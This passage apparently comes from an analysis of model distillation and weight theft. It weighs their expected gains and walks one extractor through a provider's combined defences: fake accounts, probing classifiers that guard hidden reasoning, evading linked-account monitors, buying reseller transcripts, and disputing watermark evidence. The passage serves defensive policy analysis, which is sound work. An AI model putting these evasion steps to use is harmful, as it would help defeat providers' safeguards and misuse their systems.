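where V is the value of the stolen weights or of the distilled model, C is the cost of each attempt, and s is the chance that the theft succeeds. Suppose a distilled model is worth $50 million and costs $5 million, for a gain of $45 million. The weights are worth $300 million, but an attempt costs $30 million and succeeds one time in five, so its expected gain is $30 million. If new defences reduce the distilled model's value to $40 million and raise its cost to $15 million, distillation gains only $25 million and theft becomes the better bet.

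The argument is sound, but it leaves out alternatives that are easier than stealing the weights. A company that is good at running false accounts may be unable to break into a data centre, and theft carries much greater legal and diplomatic risks. The extractors in Anthropic's September report mostly switched to something readily available, such as another pool of accounts or a model with weaker safeguards. In none of the report's distillation cases did a company turn to weight theft. The argument applies best to states, which may already have the skills to steal weights and which Anthropic's controls are not designed to stop. A provider that strengthens its distillation defences should therefore improve its weight security too, but it should expect most extractors to try another provider or a reseller first.

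### One extractor against a combined defence

Suppose a company wants to use 20,000 transcripts of 50 exchanges each to make its own model better at long programming jobs. The provider summarises all hidden reasoning, checks identities, limits each account to 200 exchanges a day, looks for linked accounts and watermarks its text.

The company starts by buying false accounts at $200 each. If an account lasts two days, it yields 400 exchanges, or eight transcripts. The company therefore needs 2,500 accounts, which cost $500,000 in total. Access control has made the data expensive, but the company can still afford it.

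Next, the company sends trial requests to see whether it can get past the summaries. The provider's classifiers block most of them and it bans the accounts, but a few requests may work. When the company begins its main collection, a monitor detects that many new accounts share a narrow interest. The provider has to keep records for this monitoring to work. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data for its most capable models so that it can compare requests over time. Khilar's monitor needed at least eight weeks of history, so the provider would have to keep summaries of each account's topics for longer than 30 days.

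Suppose the provider bans the whole group after 1,000 accounts have collected 8,000 transcripts, fewer than the roughly 10,000 that Anthropic counts as a successful attack. The company then buys the other 12,000 transcripts from a reseller whose users were doing real programming work. Access control can't stop the purchase, but output restriction still helps because those transcripts contain the code and the answers but only a shortened account of the reasoning.

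The company trains its student on all 20,000 transcripts, then uses RL. The RL requires thousands of programming tasks with tests. The company gets these from another provider's model, so the first provider sees none of those requests. The two providers might discover the link if they shared information. RL may also repair some of the damage that the summaries did.

Finally, the company sells access to its new model and keeps the weights private. The provider can still test the model's answers for its watermark, as long as the provider guesses that programming was the target and later training hasn't hidden the signal. If the test is positive, the company can show the reseller's invoice and say it bought the data in good faith.
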